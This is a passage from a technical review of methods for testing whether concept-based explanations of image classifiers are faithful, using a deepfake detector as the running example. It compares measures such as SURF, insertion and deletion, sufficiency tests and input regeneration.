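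Contribution maps are harder to calculate for the deepfake detector because it is nonlinear above the 12th block. The effect of one unit of a concept can therefore vary from image to image, so the simple product doesn't apply directly. Vanian and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it.

They show both kinds of map for a fake that the detector classified correctly. "Fake-eyes" is active around the eyes and "fake-mouth" around the mouth, so they conclude that the detector is reacting to specific artefacts there. The presence maps can't establish this. The contribution maps are better evidence, provided the calculation works at this depth. An experimenter could check the calculation by setting "fake-mouth" to neutral and comparing the resulting drop in the "fake" score with the drop the contribution map predicts.

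### Heatmaps and the doubts about them

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, produces a heatmap without using concepts. It measures how sensitive a class score is to each channel of a late layer, and averages that sensitivity over all positions to get a weight *α*ₖ for channel *k*. It then adds up the channels' activation maps *A*ₖ using those weights and sets negative values to zero:

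heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ).

Unlike a presence map, a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the upper part of the network, but it doesn't identify which feature the detector responded to. If the mouth is red in the heatmap, that feature may have been distorted teeth, a blurred lip or the edge of a pasted region.

Vanian and colleagues show a Grad-CAM heatmap next to the union of all the presence maps for the same face. Agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the concept explanation is faithful, because "real-skin", "background" and "fake-forehead" occur in practically every image and would be part of the union whatever the detector had relied on.

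A concept explanation can be more specific than a heatmap, and more useful for understanding an error. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a basketball picture that a network classified as volleyball. The heatmaps for the two classes don't make the reason for the error clear. The concept breakdown shows that a ball, jerseys and players' limbs contributed to both classes.

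Convincing pictures can be poor evidence about a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Guided backpropagation, then a popular method, produced nearly the same heatmaps even though much of what the network had learned was gone. Grad-CAM passed the test because its heatmaps changed when the weights did.

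Presence maps would fail the same test by construction, because randomising everything above the 12th block while holding the concept detectors fixed would leave every map unchanged.

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a different problem with feature visualisations, which are artificial images optimised to activate part of a network strongly. They altered networks so that these images showed arbitrary patterns while the networks behaved normally on ordinary photographs. They also found that unaltered networks process these images differently from natural ones. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the five example patches in the deepfake study, which are real images, but they too are extreme examples.

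The choice of labelled images can also change an explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same network using different labelled datasets (probe datasets) and got substantially different explanations. They also found that people could handle at most about 32 concepts. The deepfake study uses 16, but Doumanoglou and colleagues learn hundreds of directions for ResNet18, far more than that limit.

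Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be misleading, because they give each direction the label it overlaps best, even when the best match is poor. When a seemingly irrelevant concept influences a class, they consider three explanations: the network may really be sensitive to the concept, the effect may be tiny, or the concept may have the wrong label, which a low IoU would suggest.

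### Recognisable directions are not always more influential

The comparison with principal components described earlier was for ResNet18, one of five networks that Doumanoglou and colleagues tested. They measured recognisability by precision, and influence by the absolute value of the sensitivity score from the correction test, averaged over all directions and classes. The table compares principal components with one of two versions of their method. The number of directions in each network is three quarters of the number of channels in the layer, which gives 384 directions for ResNet18.

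| Network | Precision, principal components | Precision, learned concepts | Influence, principal components | Influence, learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The learned concepts are much more precise in all five networks, but slightly or moderately less influential in all of them except VGG16.

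Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a less recognisable direction may mix several concepts and therefore affect many classes, while a recognisable one has a more targeted effect. Averaging over classes would then favour the mixed direction. Suppose a concept for a batter's box scored 1 for five of ResNet18's 365 classes and 0.5 for the rest. Its average would be only 0.51, even though it might be crucial for recognising baseball fields. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for a similar gap in a deepfake detector, which has only two classes.

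The table is weak evidence that recognisable concepts have less influence, because the differences outside ResNet18 are at most 0.04 and the sensitivity score ignores the size of each effect. It is better evidence that recognisability is a poor guide to influence, because precision more than doubles in every network while influence changes much less.

A second test, also on ResNet18, compared the learned encoding directions with directions calculated from labelled examples of the same concepts. The labelled directions were significantly more influential in 34% of cases. Doumanoglou and colleagues interpret any figure below 50% as a sign that the labelled directions have less influence. However, the test requires a labelled direction to be more influential than nearly every learned direction with the same label. If two learned directions shared a label and all three directions were equally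 influential, the labelled one would rank first only a third of the time. The 34% may therefore reflect duplicate labels more than a real difference in influence.

### Measuring what people see

Recent work has tried to make visual checks more systematic. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object to relying on labelled parts, because a network may use a feature that nobody has labelled. One of their network's concepts responds to ship masts, which the labelled dataset they examined doesn't include. Another responds to the blaze on a dog's face, which is smaller than any area labelled in the dataset.

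Their alternative, the C²-score, measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. It uses DINOv2, a separate vision network, to judge similarity:

1. For each image, run DINOv2 to get a list of features at every position.
2. Average those features, giving more weight to positions that contributed more to the concept's activation.
3. Compare the averages for every pair of images by their cosine similarity, giving more weight to images in which the concept is stronger.
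4. Subtract the similarity obtained for a "random" concept with random maps.

The subtraction matters because any two photographs have some similarity in DINOv2's features. Concepts from FaCT had a C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for individual channels of a similar network.

The C²-score needs no part labels, but it depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity. If DINOv2 represents real and manipulated mouths similarly, a concept that mixes the two could still get a high score. Anyone using the score on a deepfake detector should first check that DINOv2 can separate the relevant artefacts.

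Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of concepts on a five-point scale. Each concept was shown with the ten images that activated it most. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than individual channels, in both early and late layers. For some concepts, one group also saw maps of the pixels responsible for the activation, while another group saw only the images. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for a concept that responds to upward-facing curves.

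The effect of the maps may be smaller than the published comparison suggests, because the comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. Concepts chosen for low ratings from one group tend to get higher ratings from another group even without maps, because some of the low ratings were due to chance. A fairer comparison would include all concepts or choose them using a third group's ratings.

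The ratings also measure only whether people find a meaning in a concept, and that meaning may differ from what the detector responds to. Volunteers could all interpret "fake-forehead" as a forehead artefact and give it five points, even if the detector was responding to the hairline.

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, change the image instead. They used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four datasets, and tested three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One set of concept values came from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and another from a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about each picture.

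They divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out different combinations of them 50 times, and recorded how each concept's value changed. They then fitted a simpler model to estimate which regions the concept depended on. Their "attribution accuracy" is how often those regions matched the clinically relevant ones. Their "faithfulness" is the correlation between how much relevant evidence they removed and how much the concept's value changed. The table shows the MedSAM results for one dataset, HRF.

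| Concept | Attribution accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Blood vessels | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Optic disc | 0.83 | 0.39 |

The concept that matches clinical regions worst has the highest faithfulness score, and the concept that matches them best has the lowest. With ten photographs, this order could easily be due to chance, and on another dataset, ODIR5K, the two measures rank the concepts in the same order. The results are still a good reason to audit each concept separately, because an average over the three would hide the differences between them. With the vision-language model, blood vessels had the highest faithfulness in all four datasets, at 0.58 to 0.71, while lesions and the optic disc mostly scored much lower.

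Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital-style logo to the photographs, which should not change the explanation. They measured the overlap between the explanations before and after with the Jaccard index (IoU). For MedSAM's blood vessels, the overlap was 0.66 to 0.72 after adding a date, but only 0.25 to 0.43 after adding a logo. The same check would be easy to run on a deepfake detector. If a logo in the corner changed the "fake-mouth" map, the concept's name would be in doubt.

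In the study, "faithfulness" means that a concept's value depends on the right part of the image, which is narrower than the meaning needed here. The study has no classifier that turns the three concepts into a diagnosis, so it can't test whether a diagnosis depends on them.

### What the editing tests cannot check

Neither editing test uses the concepts' names. If somebody renamed "fake-mouth" as "real-nose" and shuffled the other names too, the edited representations and both success rates would stay the same. Only inspection or labelled data can show that the names are wrong. This matters because a judge or an investigator would read the names.

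Looking at the concepts can also reveal faults in the edits. A concept transfer may put "fake-mouth" on the cheek of a turned head, and the borrowed mask in a correction may put "real-eyes" on a forehead. Both edits could still count as successes, but drawing the edited concept's map over the source or corrected image would show the mistake.

The names given to concepts should be tested separately. One group of people could write a description of each concept from some of its example images. A second group would read only the description and predict which of two new faces has more of the concept. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The faces should cover the whole range of concept strengths, because a description that works only for the most extreme examples is not much use for an ordinary video.

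Some deepfake artefacts may be invisible to people, in which case controlled changes to the images would work better. An experimenter could manipulate only the mouth in a set of real videos and check that "fake-mouth" rises while "fake-nose" stays about the same. This would test the concept's whole name, including the word "fake", without requiring anyone to see the artefact.

The table compares the visual checks with the two editing tests.

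| Check | Claim it tests | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Most strongly activating patches | The strongest examples share a recognisable feature | The concept differs at ordinary strengths, or has no effect on the verdict |
| Presence map | The concept detector responds at a particular place | The response depends on pixels elsewhere, or the verdict ignores the concept |
| Intersection over union | The response coincides with a labelled region | The true feature has no label, or the verdict ignores the concept |
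| C²-score | The concept picks out similar things across images | The name is wrong, or the verdict ignores the concept |
| User ratings | People find a common meaning in the examples | People agree on the wrong meaning, or the verdict ignores the concept |
| Masking parts of the image | The concept's value depends on the relevant region | The verdict ignores the concept |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | A region matters to the class score | The important feature is not the one people see there |
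| Contribution map | Each concept adds a certain amount to the class score | The names are wrong, or the concepts are blends |
| Concept transfer | The concepts together can carry a prediction to another image | The names are wrong, the concepts are blends, or most pairs already shared a prediction |
| Correction test | Editing concepts can turn a wrong label into the right one | The names are wrong, other directions work equally well, or the edits also break correct predictions |

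## Other faithfulness measurements to set beside the two tests

Neither concept transfer nor the correction test checks an explanation's claims about how much each concept matters. Both score only the predicted label, so an edit that lowers the probability of "fake" from 51% to 49% counts as much as one that lowers it from 99% to 1%. Both also edit a detector's representation along directions learned from that same detector. Other measurements address some of these limitations, though some take much more work than others.

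### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

A faithful explanation should contain enough information to work out what the network will output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this idea into a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). A surrogate is a formula that calculates the class scores from the explanation alone. SURF's surrogate multiplies the amount of each concept in the image by the concept's importance for a class, then adds the results. For class *i*,

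*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ *α*ᵢₖ*u*ᵢₖ,

where *u*ᵢₖ is the amount of concept *k* and *α*ᵢₖ is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja keep the formula simple because it stands for the reasoning that a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

They then measure the gap between the surrogate and the network in two ways. The first is the average difference in logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The second is half the sum of the differences in probability, averaged over images, which ranges from 0 to 1. Both measures include every class, not only the predicted one.

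The three-channel example shows why they use both. If we treat its score as the gap between the "fake" and "real" logits, the surrogate's score is the concepts' total contribution, which was 1.5 for the source and −2 for the target.

| Image | Network's score | Surrogate's score | Error in score | Error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Target | −5 | −2 | 3 | 0.11 |

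The surrogate gets both labels right, so comparing only the labels would show no error. The target's error in score is six times the source's, but the errors in probability are similar because the network gives the target a probability near 1 of being real. The errors in score are the same size as the contributions of the two base components, which the explanation leaves out.

### Trying the measures on known explanations

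Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so there is no correct answer against which to check a faithfulness measure. Kumar and Ahuja got around this by constructing explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, and explained its last layer, which is linear. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* describes the construction:

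- For the perfect explanation, they gave each class one concept. Its direction was the class's own weight vector, scaled to length 1, and its importance was the original length. Multiplying the two recovers the class score, apart from a constant that they add back.
- For the second explanation, they kept these directions but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1.
- For the third, they drew the directions at random too.

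A good measure should report no error for the first explanation and more error at each later step. SURF was compared with measures from two earlier explanation methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. ICE's measure rebuilds the representation from the concepts and runs it through the network's own last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure does the same but trains a small network to rebuild the representation, and it was tested in two versions with different training objectives. The table shows the error in probabilities.

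| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP, cross-entropy training | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP, L1 training | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't detect the random importances because it never uses importances. The first version of ConceptSHAP's measure ranks the explanations in the wrong order. It reproduced 9% of the network's labels from the perfect explanation and 97.6% from the fully random one. The result of any measure with trainable parts depends partly on how well they were trained, and the 9% probably reflects failed training rather than missing information, since the perfect explanation contains the class scores almost directly. The 97.6% is misleading too, because the logits behind those labels were wrong by 168 on average.

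SURF is the only measure that passes, but the trial favors it because the perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's formula, which guarantees an error of zero at the first step.

The trial also doesn't include blended concepts. If the amount of a concept is the inner product of its direction *v*ₖ with the representation *h*, the surrogate's score is (Σₖ *α*ₖ*v*ₖ) · *h*. Any set of directions with the same weighted sum therefore gets the same error, so SURF can't distinguish "fake-mouth" from a blend any better than a full concept transfer can.

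### What the trial would ask of concept transfer

Nobody appears to have tested concept transfer this way, but part of the result can be predicted from how the test works. At the last layer of a two-label detector, the perfect explanation would be a single direction, the difference between the "fake" and "real" weight vectors. Every transfer would succeed, as with the concept that was just the network's score.

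Concept transfer would fail this step for the same reason as ICE's measure. A transfer uses only the directions, so random importances would not change the result. In the deepfake study, the closest thing to importances is the sensitivity scores, and shuffling them among the 16 concepts would not change the 87.34%. The correction test should do better, since shuffled scores would lead the experimenter to edit the wrong concepts, often in the wrong direction.

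Fully random directions should lower the transfer score, but perhaps not by much. The last layer of a standard Xception network has 2,048 channels, so one random direction accounts for almost none of the difference between two images. The hybrid would be nearly identical to the source, and the transfer would succeed whenever the two images already had the same prediction. In the mix of random pairs estimated earlier for the deepfake study, 66.1% of pairs do. On differing pairs alone, the score would fall from 100% to nearly zero, which is the kind of drop the trial is meant to detect.

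The trial would be harder to set up at the 12th block, because nobody knows a perfect set of linear concepts for the nonlinear layers above it.

### How published methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts without labels, each using five concepts per class. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the surrogate's ordering of all 101 classes matches the network's. The last row is the trial's fully random explanation, which had only one concept per class.

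| Method | Error in probabilities | Labels reproduced | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| Fully random | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

CRAFT reproduces nine labels out of ten, but its probabilities are about as wrong as those from random directions. Any test that counts only labels, including concept transfer, can therefore miss errors in the probabilities.

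Part of CRAFT's error may come from a mismatch in units, though. SURF's formula requires the amount that one unit of a concept adds to a logit. CRAFT's importances describe how much of the variation in the output a concept accounts for, while ICE's importances count how often a push along the concept raises the class score. The deepfake study's sensitivity scores are similar counts. Multiplying all of a method's importances by one well-chosen constant might reduce the error considerably, but it would barely change the order of the classes, and CRAFT's rank correlation of 0.068 means that most of that order is wrong too.

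Kumar and Ahuja give a different reason for the poor scores. Most of these methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts describe images of other classes badly. For example, the surrogate has to calculate a "chair" score for a picture of an aeroplane using concepts learned only from images of chairs.

Results on faces were just as uneven. For a network that predicts facial attributes, the surrogate's accuracy was 96.6% with MCD but 50.7% with CDISCO, about chance level. For a network that estimates age, the surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by an average of 3.67 years with the sparse autoencoder and 32.6 years with CDISCO.

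They also suggest using SURF to choose the number of concepts. For MCD and HU-MCD, the error fell steadily as they added concepts and then levelled off, which suggests where to stop. Most of the other methods barely improved or got worse. With a curve like this, Vanian and colleagues could have chosen between 12 and 24 concepts without looking at the scores on the two tests they reported.

However, SURF works only at a network's last layer. It could be adapted to the 12th block by giving every image the same base component, such as the training average, adding back the image's own concepts, and running the upper part of the detector. The gap between the new probabilities and the original ones would show how much of the output the concepts determine. But the upper part would still do much of the computation that turns concepts into probabilities, so this version would lack the simplicity that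 Kumar and Ahuja want from a surrogate.

### Adding and removing concepts in order

Concept deletion removes concepts from the full representation one at a time, from most to least important, while the experimenter records the network's accuracy. Concept insertion adds them to a blank representation in the same order. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

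In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) score deletion by the area above the accuracy curve. If accuracy fell from 100% to zero in equal steps, the score would be 0.5. If deleting the first of 25 concepts reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, the score would be close to 1. Higher scores are better for both deletion and insertion.

They use both scores to test their own method for finding concepts. Like ICE and CRAFT, FACE looks for a small set of concepts from which it can rebuild the network's representations, but it adds a penalty when the rebuilt version leads to different predictions. With *A* for the original representations and *A*′ for the rebuilt ones, it minimises

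½‖*A* − *A*′‖² + *λ* KL(*f*(*A*) ‖ *f*(*A*′)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The table gives the results for a ResNet-34 with 25 concepts, on images the network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Score | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet | Deletion | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
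| COCO | Insertion | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| COCO | Deletion | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | Insertion | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| CelebA | Deletion | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

The penalty matters because a nearly perfect reconstruction of a representation can still lead to a different prediction. A small error in a direction to which the next layer is very sensitive may change the output more than a large error elsewhere. On ImageNet, ICE had a smaller reconstruction error than FACE (0.296 against 0.497) but a larger divergence in predictions (0.359 against 0.220). For the train class, the network classified all the original images correctly but only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions.

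Bhusal and colleagues point out that a low KL divergence also guarantees similar probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, half the sum of the absolute probability differences is at most √(KL/2). The guarantee is loose, because FACE's average divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet still allows an average gap of up to 0.33 on the scale SURF uses.

FACE's lead is also partly circular, because FACE is trained to find concepts that preserve predictions and the insertion score rewards the same property. This weakens the comparison with methods trained without that objective, though it doesn't mean FACE's concepts are bad.

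All three methods have their lowest or near-lowest deletion scores on CelebA, where the network has only four labels. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes. A deepfake detector has only two, so the problem would be worse. If the detector labeled every image "fake" after the concepts were removed, its accuracy would still be about 78% on a test set with the deepfake study's mix of real and fake faces, and the deletion score would look poor even if the ranking were perfect. Recording the probability of each image's original label, separately for real and fake faces, would avoid this.

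Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether because setting a concept to zero may not remove it or may disturb other concepts, and the result may be off-distribution. In one case they give, the choice of measure affects the ranking. A deletion test had put HU-MCD ahead of MCD, but with SURF, MCD overtook HU-MCD as the number of concepts grew.

Their objection is reasonable, but SURF can't yet replace deletion at a middle layer. The deepfake study's neutral point is probably a better baseline than zero.

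### Comparing important concepts with random ones

A deletion score is hard to interpret without knowing what removing other concepts would have done. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide that comparison in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their classifier uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One added layer converts the image into concept strengths, and another does the same for each class name. The score for a class is the sum of the five largest products of the image's and the class name's strengths for the same concept, after normalisation.

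The sufficiency test kept only the *k* concepts that contributed most to the prediction, and the comprehensiveness test removed those concepts. Both tests used the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images, and each was repeated with *k* concepts drawn at random from those that had contributed positively. Accuracy before any change was 81.74%.

| *k* | Keep top concepts | Keep random concepts | Remove top concepts | Remove random concepts |
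|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

The rows for one to three concepts are more informative than the last row, even though keeping the top five concepts preserves practically all of the accuracy. In the random columns, keeping five concepts preserves most of it too, because each prediction involves only about ten candidate concepts and a random five usually include several important ones. The classifier also uses only five concepts per class score, so keeping the top five changes almost nothing by design.

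Even there, the result is less surprising than it looks. The classifier computes the class score as a sum of contributions, so removing the largest ones must lower it most. The same test would be more demanding for the deepfake detector, where several nonlinear layers separate the concepts from the output and a predicted contribution could easily be wrong. Vanian and colleagues report no such comparison for their 16 concepts.

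Shi and colleagues also ran a version of the correction test that counts the errors the intervention introduces. For each image, they strengthened the concepts that an object detector had marked as present, then classified the image again. The unit of strength is the 90th percentile of the positive concept values.

| Added strength | Errors corrected | Correct predictions broken | Net change in correct images |
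|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 2.67% | +2,660 |
| 1 | 51.06% | 7.80% | +1,474 |
| 2 | 52.81% | 17.28% | −2,240 |

The strongest edit corrects the largest share of errors and leaves the classifier worse than before. A correction rate alone, like the deepfake study's 99.8%, can't show whether an edit improved the classifier or made it worse.

As a control, they shuffled which concept each mark referred to while keeping the number of marks per image. With the mildest edit, accuracy was 81.08% with the shuffled marks and 87.06% with the correct ones. The gap was much larger on a dataset of bird species (53.54% and 83.16%). So the benefit depends on strengthening the right concepts.

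However, the concept marks may leak the true class. When Shi and colleagues marked concepts in the training images, the object detector searched only for concepts on the list for the image's true class. If they marked the test images the same way, the marks carry information about the true class, and strengthening those concepts favours that class even when the image gives little evidence for them. Shuffling destroys that information too, so the control can't rule out this leak.

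### Regenerating the input

All these measurements, like the two editing tests, read or change the network's own internal values. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, object that this makes the intervention and the explanation share parameters. The deepfake study is a clear case, because the upper part of the detector was used both to train the concept directions and to evaluate the edits. An edit might succeed because training had found directions that those particular weights respond to. The directions are also specific to one detector, so researchers can't apply the same edit to another and compare the results.

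Their alternative is to change the input and leave the detector alone. They studied detectors that score each moment of a surveillance video for signs of crime or accident. These detectors don't read pixels. They read features from a separate, pretrained encoder, and the method regenerates those features:

1. A vision-language model watches each video and lists the agents, their actions and the outcomes, with links between them. In one video, the police and a pickup truck are agents, a collision and an arrest are actions, and the truck stopping is an outcome.
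2. A second model learns to predict this graph from the video's features and to summarise it in 512 numbers.
3. A diffusion model, which turns noise into data step by step, learns to reconstruct the features with the help of the summary.
4. To run the test, the experimenter adds noise to a video's features and reconstructs them twice, once with the full graph and once with part of it removed.
5. The detector scores both versions, and the difference is the result.

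The difference is measured in points of AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous frame above a random normal one. Because the comparison is between two reconstructions, damage from regeneration itself should largely cancel out. That damage was small anyway in the main experiment, at most 0.30 points across six detectors.

Removing every chain that led to an outcome lowered the detectors' AUC by 4.23 to 6.78 points. Removing the same number of random parts of the graph changed the AUC by −1.45 to 1.13 points. The random removal altered the typical video's features more, so the size of the change in features doesn't explain the drop in AUC.

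D'Amicantonio and Bondarev then checked whether their training had produced the result. In the main version, they trained the graph summary to change sharply when the outcome chains were missing, but trained the diffusion model only to reconstruct. The table shows the range of AUC points lost across the six detectors for this version and two alternatives.

| What training pushed apart | Outcome chains removed | Random parts removed |
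|---|---|---|
| Graph summaries only | 4.23 to 6.78 | −1.45 to 1.13 |
| Graph summaries and regenerated features | −2.10 to 42.81 | 9.56 to 42.48 |
| Neither | 0.23 to 2.22 | 0.30 to 1.00 |

The second row shows the distortion that regeneration can cause. A generator trained to exaggerate the difference between versions produced strange features whenever it was given an unfamiliar graph, and the detectors responded to those features. With some detectors, random deletions did far more harm than removing the outcomes.

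The third row is harder to interpret. Without the special training, the second model predicted the graphs just as accurately, but removing the outcomes no longer had a distinct effect. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev conclude that the training makes the intervention precise. A sceptic could reply that the effect appears only when training creates it, one stage earlier than in the second row.

Another of their results supports the sceptic. Regenerating the features with no graph changed the AUC by at most 0.15 points. If the detectors lost accuracy because information about outcomes was missing, removing the whole graph should hurt at least as much as removing part of it. The partial graph seems to steer the generator toward different features rather than just withholding information. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev interpret the score change only as dependence on content that the graph controls, not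 as the removal of a concept.

The method also gives little information about single concepts. Removing one item from an outcome chain slightly improved the AUC of all six detectors. The size of the effect also depends on the amount of noise. Losses were 0.36 to 1.09 points at a low setting and 10.79 to 19.41 at a high one, so no single figure measures how much a detector relies on outcomes.

Regeneration would be a particular problem for a deepfake detector, which does read pixels. A generated face is a manipulated face, so the detector might classify every regenerated image as fake, whatever the experimenter had removed. Subtracting the score of a baseline reconstruction wouldn't help if both versions already had the maximum fake score. The experimenter would first have to show that the detector still classifies real faces as real after they are regenerated with nothing removed.

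The same idea can be applied with less work to explanations written in English. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev asked a system that produces both a description and an anomaly score to ignore a named element of the scene, such as an earthquake. In three videos, the score hardly changed, whether or not the description did. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a fluent explanation can be disconnected from the score.

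### Choosing a measurement

The right choice depends on which claim is in doubt and on how much work the answer is worth.

| Question | Measurement | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader calculate the output from the concepts and their importances? | Surrogate error | Almost no computation at the last layer, but importances in the right units; a middle layer needs an adapted version |
| Is the ranking of the concepts right? | Insertion and deletion | One run of the upper part per concept and image, plus a defensible definition of "removed" |
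| Do the top concepts matter more than others? | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | The same runs, repeated for many random draws |
| Does the verdict depend on content in the input, and do other detectors depend on it too? | Input regeneration | A trained generator, annotations of the content, and separate controls for the generator's own effects |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are the obvious measurements to try first on the deepfake detector, because the directions already exist and the lower part of the network needs to run only once per image. The experimenter would rank the 16 concepts for each face by their estimated contribution, set the top three to neutral, and measure how much the original label's probability drops. They would then compare this with the drop from setting three random concepts to neutral. About 49% of random draws would include at least one of the top three,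 so the experimenter should also report results for draws from only the other 13.

Regeneration is worth the effort mainly when someone needs to compare several detectors or suspects that the concept directions exploit a quirk of one detector's weights. It can't show which internal concept produced the effect, so it complements the internal edits but doesn't replace them.
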